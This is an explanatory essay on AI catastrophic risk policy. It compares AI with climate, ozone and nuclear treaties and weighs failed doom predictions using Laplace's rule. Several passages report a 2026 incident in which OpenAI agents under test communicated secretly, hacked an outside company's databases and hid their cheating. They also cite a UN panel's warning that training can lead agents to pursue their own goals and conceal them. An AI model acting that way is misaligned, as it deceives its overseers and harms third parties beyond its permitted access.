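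Calculations from known physics can also be wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to explode with the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. They had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the actual force was 15 million tonnes.

### Weitzman on extremes that nobody can rule out

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that ignorance about extreme outcomes can itself be a reason to act. Climate studies at the time left roughly a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by more than 7°C. Scientists have almost no observations that bear on such extreme warming, so they cannot tell how quickly its probability falls as the warming gets worse. Weitzman thought this ignorance gives the range of outcomes a "fat tail", meaning the worst cases remain fairly probable.

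Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of the warming makes the damage ten times worse.

| Each doubling of the warming is | Its contribution to expected damage | Total expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times less likely | Halves each time | Finite |
| 5 times less likely | Doubles each time | No limit |

In the second row, the worst cases dominate the sum however unlikely they are. Weitzman called his version of this result the "dismal theorem". In his model, people's wellbeing falls without limit as they approach having nothing, so society should spend almost any amount to avoid the extremes. He mentioned runaway computer systems as another catastrophe to which this reasoning might apply.

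William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result depends on treating the possible loss as infinite. People accept small chances of death whenever they drive, so they evidently don't treat death as an infinite loss. Extinction is also a finite loss if only people alive today count, so the argument again depends on a probability that nobody knows. Weitzman accepted that the loss needed some limit, and his results were very sensitive to where he set it.

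The argument can also support opposite policies. Slowing AI might carry its own poorly understood risk of an extreme outcome, such as a reckless government developing the most powerful systems first. If slowing AI and not slowing it both have fat-tailed risks, Weitzman's reasoning gives no way to decide between them.

More evidence can shrink a fat tail. By 2021 the IPCC thought there was only about a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause more than 5°C of warming. When Weitzman was writing, the threshold for a 5% chance was 7°C. His argument is therefore a good reason to fund research into how large the risk from AI is, but a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on reducing that risk.

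### Panels modelled on the IPCC

Chatonsky wants an Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence that is independent of companies and governments and reports about every six months. The United Nations had already created a similar panel when he wrote this in June 2026. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve three-year terms, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa lead it.

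| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Set up | 1988 | 2025 |
| Main reports | A full assessment every five to seven years | Every year, with shorter briefs in between |
| Role of governments | They approve each summary line by line | They do not approve the findings |
| Subject | Climate change | AI outside military use |

Line-by-line approval is slow and lets governments soften the wording, but they find it hard to disown a summary they have approved. The UN panel can publish within weeks of an event, but governments can ignore it more easily. Its mandate also excludes military AI, so it doesn't cover one of the routes to catastrophe that RAND examined, in which a government gives AI a role in nuclear decisions.

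The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first publication, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. It covers seven subjects, from the science of AI to child safety. The panel warns mainly that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. It found that there are few methods for controlling highly autonomous systems and that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also said that governments need evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa said the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. That rule makes the findings more credible but tends to exclude dangers that researchers still dispute.

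On 21 September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, which it summarised in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of AI: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. All three were present in a real system that summer. The panel first concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and Bloomberg's editors interpreted the year's incidents the same way. But the panel worried more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. Stronger barriers around a test would fix the security problem, but they would not stop training from producing such agents.

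The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. The IPCC was similarly cautious at first. In 1990 it could not attribute the observed warming to people. In 1995 it found a "discernible" human influence, and it did not call that influence unequivocal until 2021. Bengio has said that the world had decades to respond to climate change and may not have that long with AI. If he is right, governments will have to decide what to do about AI with evidence more like what the IPCC had in 1990 than in 2021.

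## Climate, ozone and nuclear treaties as models for an agreement on AI

Governments can agree that a danger is real and still do too little about it, because each would rather leave the work to others. Climate change is the usual example. But governments have phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and agreed limits on nuclear weapons, and people who want an international agreement on AI look to those treaties for guidance. How useful a treaty is as a model depends on what countries gained by complying and whether they could tell that others were complying.

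### Barrett's types of global public good

The economist Scott Barrett studies global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped to pay for them. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), he explains that a national government can provide public goods such as defence because it can force citizens to pay taxes. No world government can tax countries, so each has a reason to free-ride, or enjoy the benefit while others pay. The incentive to free-ride is much stronger for some goods than for others. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016) reproduces Barrett's classification and applies it to AI.

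| Type | What the result depends on | Example | Closest part of AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best attempt by any country or group | Deflecting an asteroid | Discovering how to make AI safe |
| Weakest link | The country that does least | Eradicating smallpox | Keeping dangerous models from thieves |
| Combined effort | The total of what all countries do | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Repairing software that AI could attack |
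| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not testing nuclear weapons | Not racing to build dangerous systems |

Grace classes safety research as a problem of single best effort and avoiding a race as one of mutual restraint. She does not discuss model theft or vulnerable software, but they fit the other two types reasonably well. One stolen copy of a model may be enough to do harm, and each computer that is repaired leaves attackers with one fewer to exploit.

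In a commentary for Resources, an environmental policy magazine, Barrett imagined an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years. He was confident that someone would pay to deflect it, because survival would be worth the full cost even to a single country acting alone. Smallpox was harder because every country had to take part. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and if nobody had isolated the patient and vaccinated the people around him, the disease might still exist. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and Barrett doubted that the world could have eradicated smallpox if the effort had started later.

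AI safety research is partly like deflecting an asteroid, because one group's success can help everyone. If one laboratory finds a way to make AI systems safe and publishes it, every other developer can use it. But some may not if it makes their systems slower or more expensive. If one unsafe system could cause a catastrophe, safety depends on the least careful developer, so more research can't replace an agreement.

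Mutual restraint is hard because each country has to trust the others. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect each other's tests. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to check for them.

### Why countries rarely cut emissions alone

Suppose ten equal countries can each cut their emissions. A cut costs the country making it 4 units and benefits every country, including that one, by 1 unit.

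| Countries that cut | Result for each that cuts | Result for each that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 − 4 = −3 | 1 |
| Nine | 9 − 4 = 5 | 9 |
| All ten | 10 − 4 = 6 | – |

A country that cuts emissions alone loses 3, but if all ten cut, each gains 6. Yet each country is 3 better off not cutting, whatever the others do. If the other nine cut, for example, the tenth gains 9 by free-riding and only 6 by joining them. More climate research won't change this, because a country can accept all the science and still prefer to let the others act.

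The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did little to solve the problem of climate change. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009), a review of Barrett's book of the same name, explains that only the 38 richest countries had to limit their emissions, which left more than 150 others free to do nothing. Even the countries with limits had little reason to respect them. When Barrett wrote his commentary, Canada was more than 30% over its limit and faced no penalty that would make it comply.

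Countries could enforce a pollution treaty by threatening to resume polluting if anyone cheats. Barrett thinks this can work between two countries, such as the United States and Canada cleaning up the Great Lakes. With many countries the threat isn't credible, because resuming pollution to punish one cheat would hurt everyone else, including the countries doing the punishing. Most countries, for example, carried on with the Kyoto Protocol even after the United States refused to join. An agreement on AI would have an advantage here, since two countries, the United States and China, lead AI development.

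### When a developer would hold back for its own sake

A developer that builds a dangerous AI system endangers itself as well as everyone else. Suppose that it would gain *G* by building the system, that a catastrophe would cost it *L*, and that the system has a probability *p* of causing one. If holding back would remove the risk, it should hold back when

*pL* > *G*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *G* is 10 and *L* is 1,000. The developer should then hold back if *p* is above 1%. It has reason to do so even without a treaty or concern for others, whereas a country in the climate example loses by acting alone.

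But a rival may build a similar system anyway. Suppose there are two developers, and the chance of catastrophe is the same whether one or both build. The table shows the expected result for one developer.

| Chance of catastrophe | Its choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hold back | 0 | −50 |
| | Build | −40 | −40 |
| 0.5% | Hold back | 0 | −5 |
| | Build | 5 | 5 |

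At 5%, the developer does best by doing whatever its rival does. Both would prefer that neither builds, but each will hold back only if it is sure the other will too. Economists call this an assurance problem. Smallpox was similar. Barrett thinks each country gained from eradicating it as long as all the others did so.

A developer that puts *p* at 0.5% does best to build whether or not its rival builds, and it would rather have both build than neither, so it sees a treaty as a pointless sacrifice. If one developer puts *p* at 5% and the other at 0.5%, inspections won't help, because the first will correctly expect the second to build. The dispute is then about *p*, on which people such as Ng and Hubinger disagree widely.

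"Our rivals will build it anyway" is a weaker excuse than it sounds, because it relies on the table's assumption that one system is enough to create the whole risk. If each system carried an independent 5% risk, two would carry a combined risk of 9.75%, and a developer that held back would cut it to 5%. That reduction is worth 47.5 to the developer, far more than the 10 it gives up. But a developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may believe that holding back would increase the risk. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind when it dropped its general promise to pause.

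Competition for customers can make AI more like climate change. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%, and a developer gains 10 by building alone but only 2 if both build, because they share the market. Each still does better by building, but both end up with −3, when they could have had 0 if neither built. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the same problem in safety work. If one company tests less so that it can release sooner, the others feel pressure to follow, and all of them end up less careful than they wanted to be, with much the same market shares as before.

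The formula also includes only the developer's own losses. If criminals used its system to shut down hospitals, patients would suffer most of the harm, which makes it an externality. Grey and Segerie contrast AI with the drug industry, where competition is just as fierce but companies rarely skimp on safety, because regulators can reject a drug and injured patients can sue. Laws like these increase *L* for the company, and a country can pass them without waiting for other countries. They work well for harms to outsiders, but rivals who don't trust each other need inspections, and resolving disagreement about *p* takes better evidence.

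### Hinton on knowing the cure

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told Reuters that AI might prove more urgent than climate change. For climate change, he said, "you just stop burning carbon" and eventually things will be all right, but for AI it is "not at all clear what you should do" (Carrier Management, 2023).

Hinton is right about the physics of climate change. If people stopped adding carbon dioxide to the air, warming would more or less stop, although the Earth would stay warm for centuries. But knowing this has not been enough to stop emissions, because each country still gains by leaving the cuts to others.

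The cure for AI risk could also be described simply as no longer building more capable systems. That would prevent the dangers that worry Hinton most, though it would not make existing systems safe. It sounds less like a cure because people would also have to give up the benefits. They can replace coal with solar panels and still have electricity, but nobody yet knows how to build AI far more capable than people without the danger. Hinton's contrast is therefore mainly about whether substitutes exist, which was also important to the most successful environmental treaty.

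### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and air conditioners until scientists found that these chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out CFCs on a fixed schedule. Production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade (Dugoua, 2021).

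In the example of ten countries, if a cheap substitute lowers the cost of a cut from 4 to 0.8, a country gains 0.2 even if it cuts alone. CFCs never became quite that easy to give up, but Anomaly thinks the low cost of replacing them is a large part of why Montreal did better than Kyoto.

Substitutes also changed what the manufacturers wanted. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that CFCs were becoming less profitable for DuPont, the American company that was the world's largest producer, and that regulation offered it a better market for new chemicals. Falkner (2005) recounts in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont and its British competitor ICI first opposed a binding treaty and later supported it, then competed with other producers to sell the replacements. Governments could therefore act before finished substitutes were on sale, though it helped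 that the companies expected to have some.

Trade measures dealt with free-riders. Members agreed not to trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty and threatened to ban products made with them. Suppose an outsider loses 0.5 for each member that refuses to trade with it. Once seven countries have joined, an outsider loses 3.5, more than the 3 it gains by not cutting. The remaining countries then have a reason to join, but with only two or three members the threat would have been too weak. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, the first 46 countries to ratify included all the major producers, and every country had ratified by 2009.

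| What helped in 1987 | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|
| A few companies made most CFCs | Yes, a few companies build the most capable systems |
| Producers expected to sell safer replacements | No, nobody can offer equally capable AI that is known to be safe |
| Governments could count tonnes of listed chemicals | Only in part, because they can count chips but have no agreed measure of danger |
| Members could refuse to trade with outsiders | In part, because few countries can make advanced chips |

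The most serious difference from the ozone treaty is that AI lacks a substitute like the ones that replaced CFCs. A company that learned how to prove its systems safe might lobby for strict rules, as DuPont did, because its competitors would struggle to meet them. Until a company can do that, most AI companies would lose sales by holding back.

Trade measures would also be harder to use. A ban on selling chips to countries outside the agreement might persuade a small country to sign. But the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China since 2022, so it can't use the threat of a ban on those chips to persuade China, though it could offer to lift the restrictions.

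Strong public alarm may not be essential to reaching a treaty. Dialogue Earth cites an American poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems. The United States had already signed the Montreal Protocol, and it ratified the treaty a few months later.

### Hatz on nuclear precedents

AI researchers and officials compare AI with nuclear weapons more than with CFCs. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed what scholars have learned from this comparison in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). She searched two academic databases, a collection of preprints and the web for English-language works, and followed up their references. She kept those that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history or policy. She left out works that made no recommendations for AI or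 barely engaged with a nuclear case. The 43 that remained deal with four problems:

- **Governing a new technology early.** Physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had built a bomb, with little success. Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies obtained secrets from the American bomb project. He concludes that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind and leave them little time for it.
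- **Rivalry between countries.** One model combines an arms race with a race to invent. In it, safety work can increase the danger if it encourages a developer to release a less mature system sooner.
- **International institutions.** Many proposals imitate the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons.
- **Safety rules within a country.** Regulators could require AI developers to show that their risks are below a set limit, as nuclear regulators do.

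Critics of the comparison with nuclear treaties point out that AI is a general technology with thousands of peaceful uses, whereas a nuclear weapon has one purpose. Private companies develop AI, and because it is software, it is hard to detect. It also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Governments that negotiated nuclear treaties had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, but governments today have seen no comparable AI catastrophe and disagree about the risk.

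Hatz replies that a precedent can be instructive without being a close match. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, show people what to avoid, and make bold proposals seem worth discussing. Her best example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it expected the plan to preserve America's lead. According to one of the reviewed works, China would have the same objection to an AI agreement that froze an American lead.

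This is a good lesson, but it depends on a similarity, because it applies to AI only if China would refuse for the same reason the Soviet Union did. AI being software doesn't change that, so Hatz is right that critics can't dismiss the comparison by listing differences. She also counts it as a lesson when scholars find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. In those cases, they learn mostly from facts about AI, and the nuclear policy only gives them something to test.

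Her review shows how scholars use nuclear history, but it doesn't measure how often they reach correct conclusions from it. She selected works that draw lessons from that history, so scholars who looked at it and found nothing useful are probably not among the 43.

### Monitoring chips instead of uranium

Inspectors can check compliance with a nuclear treaty because bombs need uranium or plutonium, which are rare, hard to make and radioactive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 1987 treaty that banned one type of Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody can yet examine an AI system and get an equally clear answer about what it would do.

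Several of the works Hatz reviewed propose monitoring the chips that developers use to train AI. Chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. The largest data centres also use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. One study concludes that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear treaties, if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance. Negotiators made a similar choice in 1963, when they banned only the nuclear tests they could detect.

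But chips are harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation, and their purpose is harder to judge because the same chip can train a dangerous system or recommend films. The number of chips needed for a dangerous system also falls as AI developers find ways to do more with the same hardware. By contrast, the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and that figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. If the number of chips needed for a given system halved every year, a system that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in three years. An agreement would have to keep lowering its limit, and eventually more buildings could hold that many chips than inspectors could check.

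Monitoring chips is much less useful after a model has been trained. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) notes that copying a model costs little once its developer releases the weights, while anyone who wants to copy a bomb still has to obtain the material. Running a copied model also takes chips, but far fewer than training it did. Inspectors would therefore have to find a dangerous training run before it finished.

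Nuclear treaties are in poor shape. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Its inspectors could count warheads, but effective verification can't preserve a treaty that governments no longer want.

### Lessons from climate campaigning

A climate campaigner draws five lessons for AI in *Notes from the other existential risk*, including one about thresholds. Campaigners gave governments a clear goal by asking them to keep warming below 1.5°C, but many people came to see that figure as a cliff edge. When 2024 became the first full year above it, campaigners had to explain that the fight wasn't lost. Arguments about the date of human-level AI could mislead people in the same way, because systems may become dangerous gradually. An agreement still needs a limit that inspectors can check, so its supporters should explain from the start that the limit is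 a practical choice.

For years, climate campaigners treated adaptation, such as building sea walls, as surrender. Al Gore called faith in it "a kind of laziness" in 1992, though he had changed his mind by 2008. For AI, adaptation would include repairing vulnerable software and preparing hospitals for cyberattacks. A country that protects its own hospitals gets most of the benefit, so it has little reason to free-ride and needs no treaty. But adaptation is a poor answer to extinction risk, because nobody would survive to adapt.

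Many campaigners once gave up on China because it refused binding targets for years and contributed to the failure of the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009. It now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. The campaigner concludes that a rival can become constructive, and warns against treating China as a permanent enemy on AI. The example supports this, but China, like DuPont, changed course while it was building an industry that profits from the substitute, and it would have no such reason to slow down AI.

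The other two lessons concern public pressure. Facts and frightening warnings persuaded fewer people than campaigners had hoped, and disasters such as Hurricane Sandy led to less change than the problem required. The campaigner thinks that a crisis leads to change only when a strong movement and workable ideas already exist, and that AI safety has the ideas but lacks the movement. The ozone treaty is a partial counterexample, because Americans were not especially worried when their government signed it. A movement probably matters more when the remedy is expensive.

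The campaigner admits that the comparison partly fails. Billions of people cause emissions, while only a few companies and perhaps a dozen countries matter for advanced AI, which should make agreement easier. But people claim that AI could cure cancer, a benefit nobody expected from fossil fuels, and this makes it harder to argue for restraint.

### Proposals to slow AI together in 2026

Amodei's September 2026 proposal to slow AI development has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to taking in evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month.

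Evaluators are a sensible first step if the companies face an assurance problem, in which each would hold back if it knew its rivals were doing the same. Evaluators could tell each company what the others are doing, but they would not persuade a company that considers the risk tiny. The second step, an agreement among competitors to delay their products, may break competition law unless the government allows it.

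Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, suggested a few days later that the industry had no need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to his own company's decision to delay a model. The formula predicts such a delay when a company expects to lose more than it gains from a release. But companies acting alone will delay only for dangers that would hurt them enough, and only for as long as they can tolerate competitors getting ahead.

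International cooperation on AI has started with talks. After President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. The United States calls it a "super intelligence" dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what anyone may build, and Trump said the same week that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes".

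Fujimoto and Benz would call the incident channel a confidence-building measure, which reduces danger through openness rather than limits. Such measures can come before a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the test ban that August. But they did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. If Amodei is right that powerful AI is one or two years away, the United States and China can't take nine years to get from an incident channel to a limit.

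## Failed predictions of famine as a reason to doubt AI warnings

Governments will agree to slow AI only if they believe the warnings about it, and sceptics say people have heard such warnings before. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists earlier predictions that nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming would destroy civilisation, adds AI to the list, and points out that civilisation has survived. The best-known failed prediction is Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast of famine.

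### What Ehrlich predicted

*The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) declared that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". According to Smithsonian Magazine, the 1968 text predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. A revised edition extended this to "the 1970s and 1980s" and said that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve in each year of the 1970s. Ehrlich thought nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

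Ehrlich's prediction comes to at least 100 million deaths in the 1970s. Famines in countries such as Bangladesh and Cambodia killed a few million people in that decade, and the world's death rate fell. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) puts famine deaths in the 2010s at 1.1 million, or about 110,000 a year. These figures leave out malnourished children who die of infections outside famines, so hunger kills more people than they suggest. Still, nothing like the catastrophe Ehrlich described took place.

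Ehrlich was nearly right about population. He thought it was doubling about every 35 years, and it took a little over 40 to grow from 3.5 to 7 billion. His mistake was about food. He had written that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. But in the "green revolution", farmers in Asia and Latin America planted new varieties of wheat and rice that produced far more grain when they had enough fertiliser and water, and India's wheat harvest grew by more than half between 1965 and 1970. An account on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap says Ehrlich later conceded that he had underestimated the green revolution, though he gave falling birth rates part of the credit.

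Forecasters could make the same mistake about AI. They might be right that its abilities will keep doubling but wrong that this will lead to disaster.

### Breakthrough Journal's demand for causal pathways

Two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe wrote about AI in a November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal. They claim no special knowledge of AI. They learned from their work on climate change and nuclear power to examine "the actual pathways to catastrophic outcomes" and the assumptions behind any precise-looking estimate. They think new risks usually resemble old ones and need less sweeping remedies than people expect.

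In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents communicated secretly, hacked outside databases and covered up their cheating. The writers see no need to suppose that the agents had a will of their own, because training had rewarded undetected cheating and OpenAI had set the agents impossible tasks in a poorly secured test environment with its usual safeguards switched off. They compare such tests to flying a prototype aircraft to its limits, and object when people predict catastrophe from the results.

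This explains the attack well, but it isn't very reassuring. If ordinary training can teach agents to cheat and hide it, developers could accidentally teach more capable systems the same habits. These agents also broke into another company's computers, whereas a prototype that fails over a desert harms only its crew.

The writers also call the term "misalignment" incoherent, because people use it both when a model obeys a request for a biological weapon and when it disobeys an instruction not to hack. Defining misalignment as acting against the developer's intentions resolves most of this difficulty, since developers want neither behavior.

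The writers' strongest point is their demand for specific pathways from AI to extinction. GZERO Media reports that when someone challenged Jacob Coxon to explain how AI would end humanity, he mentioned a new virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. Both could be terrible, but he didn't explain how either would kill everyone. RAND's study did examine specific pathways, and the writers correctly identify an inconsistency in it. RAND considered that AI might secretly direct factories to make greenhouse gases, but not that it might make more nuclear warheads. However, allowing for more warheads would make extinction easier.

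A prediction can explain in detail how a disaster will happen and still be wrong. Ehrlich predicted that births would exceed deaths, population would outgrow the food supply, and people would starve. Because he described each step, anyone could check them and see that the second one failed. Critics can't do this with a warning that AI will "somehow" kill everyone, which is a reason to give it less weight.

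The Breakthrough Journal writers object to far-fetched AI scenarios, which they think take time away from considering how people might misuse AI. They do not conclude that AI is safe. They consider extinction the wrong standard for judging danger, because a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be unthinkable even if humanity survived.

### What twenty failed warnings imply about the next one

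Sceptics can turn a record of failures into a number with a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has happened *s* times in *n* similar cases, then

chance that it happens next time = (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

Suppose people have given 20 comparable warnings of catastrophe and none came true. The chance that the next one comes true is then 1/22, or about 4.5%.

The rule assumes that, before anyone looks at the record, every possible chance *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A run of *n* failures has probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the failures make high values of *p* less believable. Averaging *p* with those weights gives

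∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1 ÷ (*n* + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

This base rate of 1/22 is lower than many estimates for AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that researchers discuss figures of 10%, 20% and "sometimes far higher". But the base rate is only a starting point, and evidence about AI itself can change the estimate. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the starting odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the warning is true than if it is false. A chance of 1/22 means starting odds of 1 to 21, so we can work out how strong the evidence must be to reach each estimate.

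| Final estimate | Evidence about AI needed to get there from 1/22 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 21 times likelier if the warning is true |
| 20% | 5 times likelier if the warning is true |
| 10% | 2.3 times likelier if the warning is true |
| 1% | 4.7 times likelier if the warning is false |
| 1 in 10 million | About 476,000 times likelier if the warning is false |

The failed famine predictions are a serious problem for someone who puts the risk from AI at 50%, but only a small one for someone who puts it at 10%. They give very little support to Andrew Ng's estimate of 1 in 10 million, which has to rest almost entirely on evidence about AI.

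Most of the failed warnings were about disasters that would have left survivors, so 4.5% is too high a starting estimate for the risk of extinction. If only one such disaster in a hundred would kill everyone, the risk is 0.045%, and $1 billion spent on AI would match the malaria charities if it removed about 5% of that risk. If the risk were below 1 in 41,000, the malaria charities would do more good even if the $1 billion removed all of it. Laplace's rule alone would give a risk that low only after about 41,000 failed warnings of extinction.

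The rule also treats the 20 warnings as separate pieces of evidence. Forecasts of famine, overpopulation and exhausted resources shared much of their reasoning, so they tended to fail together. If the 20 warnings count as only five independent ones, the chance that the next warning proves correct rises to 1/7, or 14%.

### Which warnings belong on the list

The answer depends heavily on which past cases count as comparable. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried several ways of choosing and combining these reference classes, and got starting estimates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 for the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction by 2070. Most of the classes did not support a better-than-even chance of extinction, but Freitas-Groff thought they gave a non-speculative reason for concern.

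GZERO Media's list of panics about technology includes scribes' attacks on early printing presses, and fears that radio would overexcite children and that television would rot people's brains. Few of the people who had these fears expected mass death, so we learn little about warnings of catastrophe by adding these panics to the 20.

Another problem with Palladium's list is that some of its dangers have not gone away. Ehrlich gave dates, so we can say he was wrong. But a nuclear war could still happen, so someone who warned in 1960 that nuclear weapons might one day destroy civilisation has not been proved wrong. Palladium accepts that people should judge each prediction's reasoning separately from the general pattern.

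As Barnett argued about analogies in general, a fair list should also include the warnings that came true, such as the pandemic warnings issued before COVID-19. If one of the 20 warnings had come true, Laplace's rule would give a 2/22, or about 9%, chance that the next one comes true.

In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject every reference class proposed for extinction by AI, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, because they think none is close enough to be useful. If they are right, a 4.5% estimate based on failed predictions of famine is no more trustworthy than a 10% estimate based on other past cases.

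### The year-2000 computer bug

Some warnings look false afterwards because people acted on them. The warnings about the ozone layer are a clear case, and those about the year-2000 bug are a disputed one. Programmers had saved space by storing years as two digits, so many computers might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Organisations spent about $300 billion preparing, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, and very little went wrong when the date came.

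Schools, small businesses and entire countries that did little to prepare for the Y2K bug had few failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin was one of the few who had predicted this. In *Y2K*, he argues that systems that depended critically on dates needed checking, but that most organisations could have waited and repaired faults as they appeared. The Conversation replies that software companies distributed repairs worldwide, which protected people who had done nothing themselves.

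Programmers who commented on Quiggin's article described faults they had found in advance. One had worked on software for medical laboratories and said the problems would have affected a company that tested samples from millions of patients in Queensland. But *Why The Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2017) reports that fewer of the chips built into machines were vulnerable than people had feared. The danger was probably real for some large systems and exaggerated for most others.

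Nobody knows how much of the spending was necessary. To find out, researchers would have had to compare prepared organisations with similar ones that neither checked their systems nor received repairs made by others. Quiggin complains that almost nobody did serious research of this kind, before or after.

The base rate depends on how people classify such cases. If two of the 20 failed warnings were about real dangers that people removed in time, Laplace's rule gives 3/22, or 14%, as the chance that the next warning is about a real danger. But anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the disaster, so they need to show what people did and how it removed the danger. This defence doesn't help Ehrlich much, because he had said that hundreds of millions would starve "in spite of any crash programs". Most AI warnings don't rule out prevention in this way. Amodei, for instance,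 thinks slowing development could greatly reduce the risk.

### The study that found four false alarms in 88

The European Environment Agency has published the best-known attempt to count false alarms. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), started from 88 cases in which critics alleged that governments had regulated a danger that was minor or did not exist. They confirmed only four:

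- the extra maize that American farmers planted in 1971 for fear of a crop disease;
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin from 1977;
- the swine flu vaccinations of 1976;
- American regulators' reluctance to allow the irradiation of food.

About a third of the 88 dangers turned out to be real. Acid rain, for example, had damaged sensitive forests in the eastern United States. The evidence on another third was still unsettled. In the remaining cases, governments had never regulated the danger, critics had looked at only one of its harms, or removing the danger would have created another one.

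The 1 in 22 from Laplace's rule estimates how often a warning comes true. Hansen and Tickner's 4 in 88 is the same fraction by coincidence, but it measures nearly the opposite, the share of alleged false alarms that were clearly false.

Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity had not posed the suspected risk. The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of environmental regulation, objected to both conditions in an article on Cambridge Network. The objection has some force. Hansen and Tickner left out the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government stopped using the vaccine. That is reasonable in a study of excessive regulation, but the claim was still a false alarm, and it led some parents not to vaccinate their children.

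If all the unsettled cases proved false, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 33, or nearly 40%. The study therefore does not establish that false alarms are rare. But lists of failed warnings need checking, since about a third of the supposed failures were real dangers. The cases were mostly about health and the environment, so they provide little evidence about extinction.

### Why no record can contain an extinction

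No list of warnings that came true could include human extinction, because nobody would have survived to add it. If 1,000 planets each faced 20 dangers, one after another, and each danger had a 10% chance of killing everyone, about 122 planets would survive all 20 (1,000 × 0.9^20). People on each of those planets could look back on 20 failed warnings of extinction, just as they could if the dangers had been imaginary.

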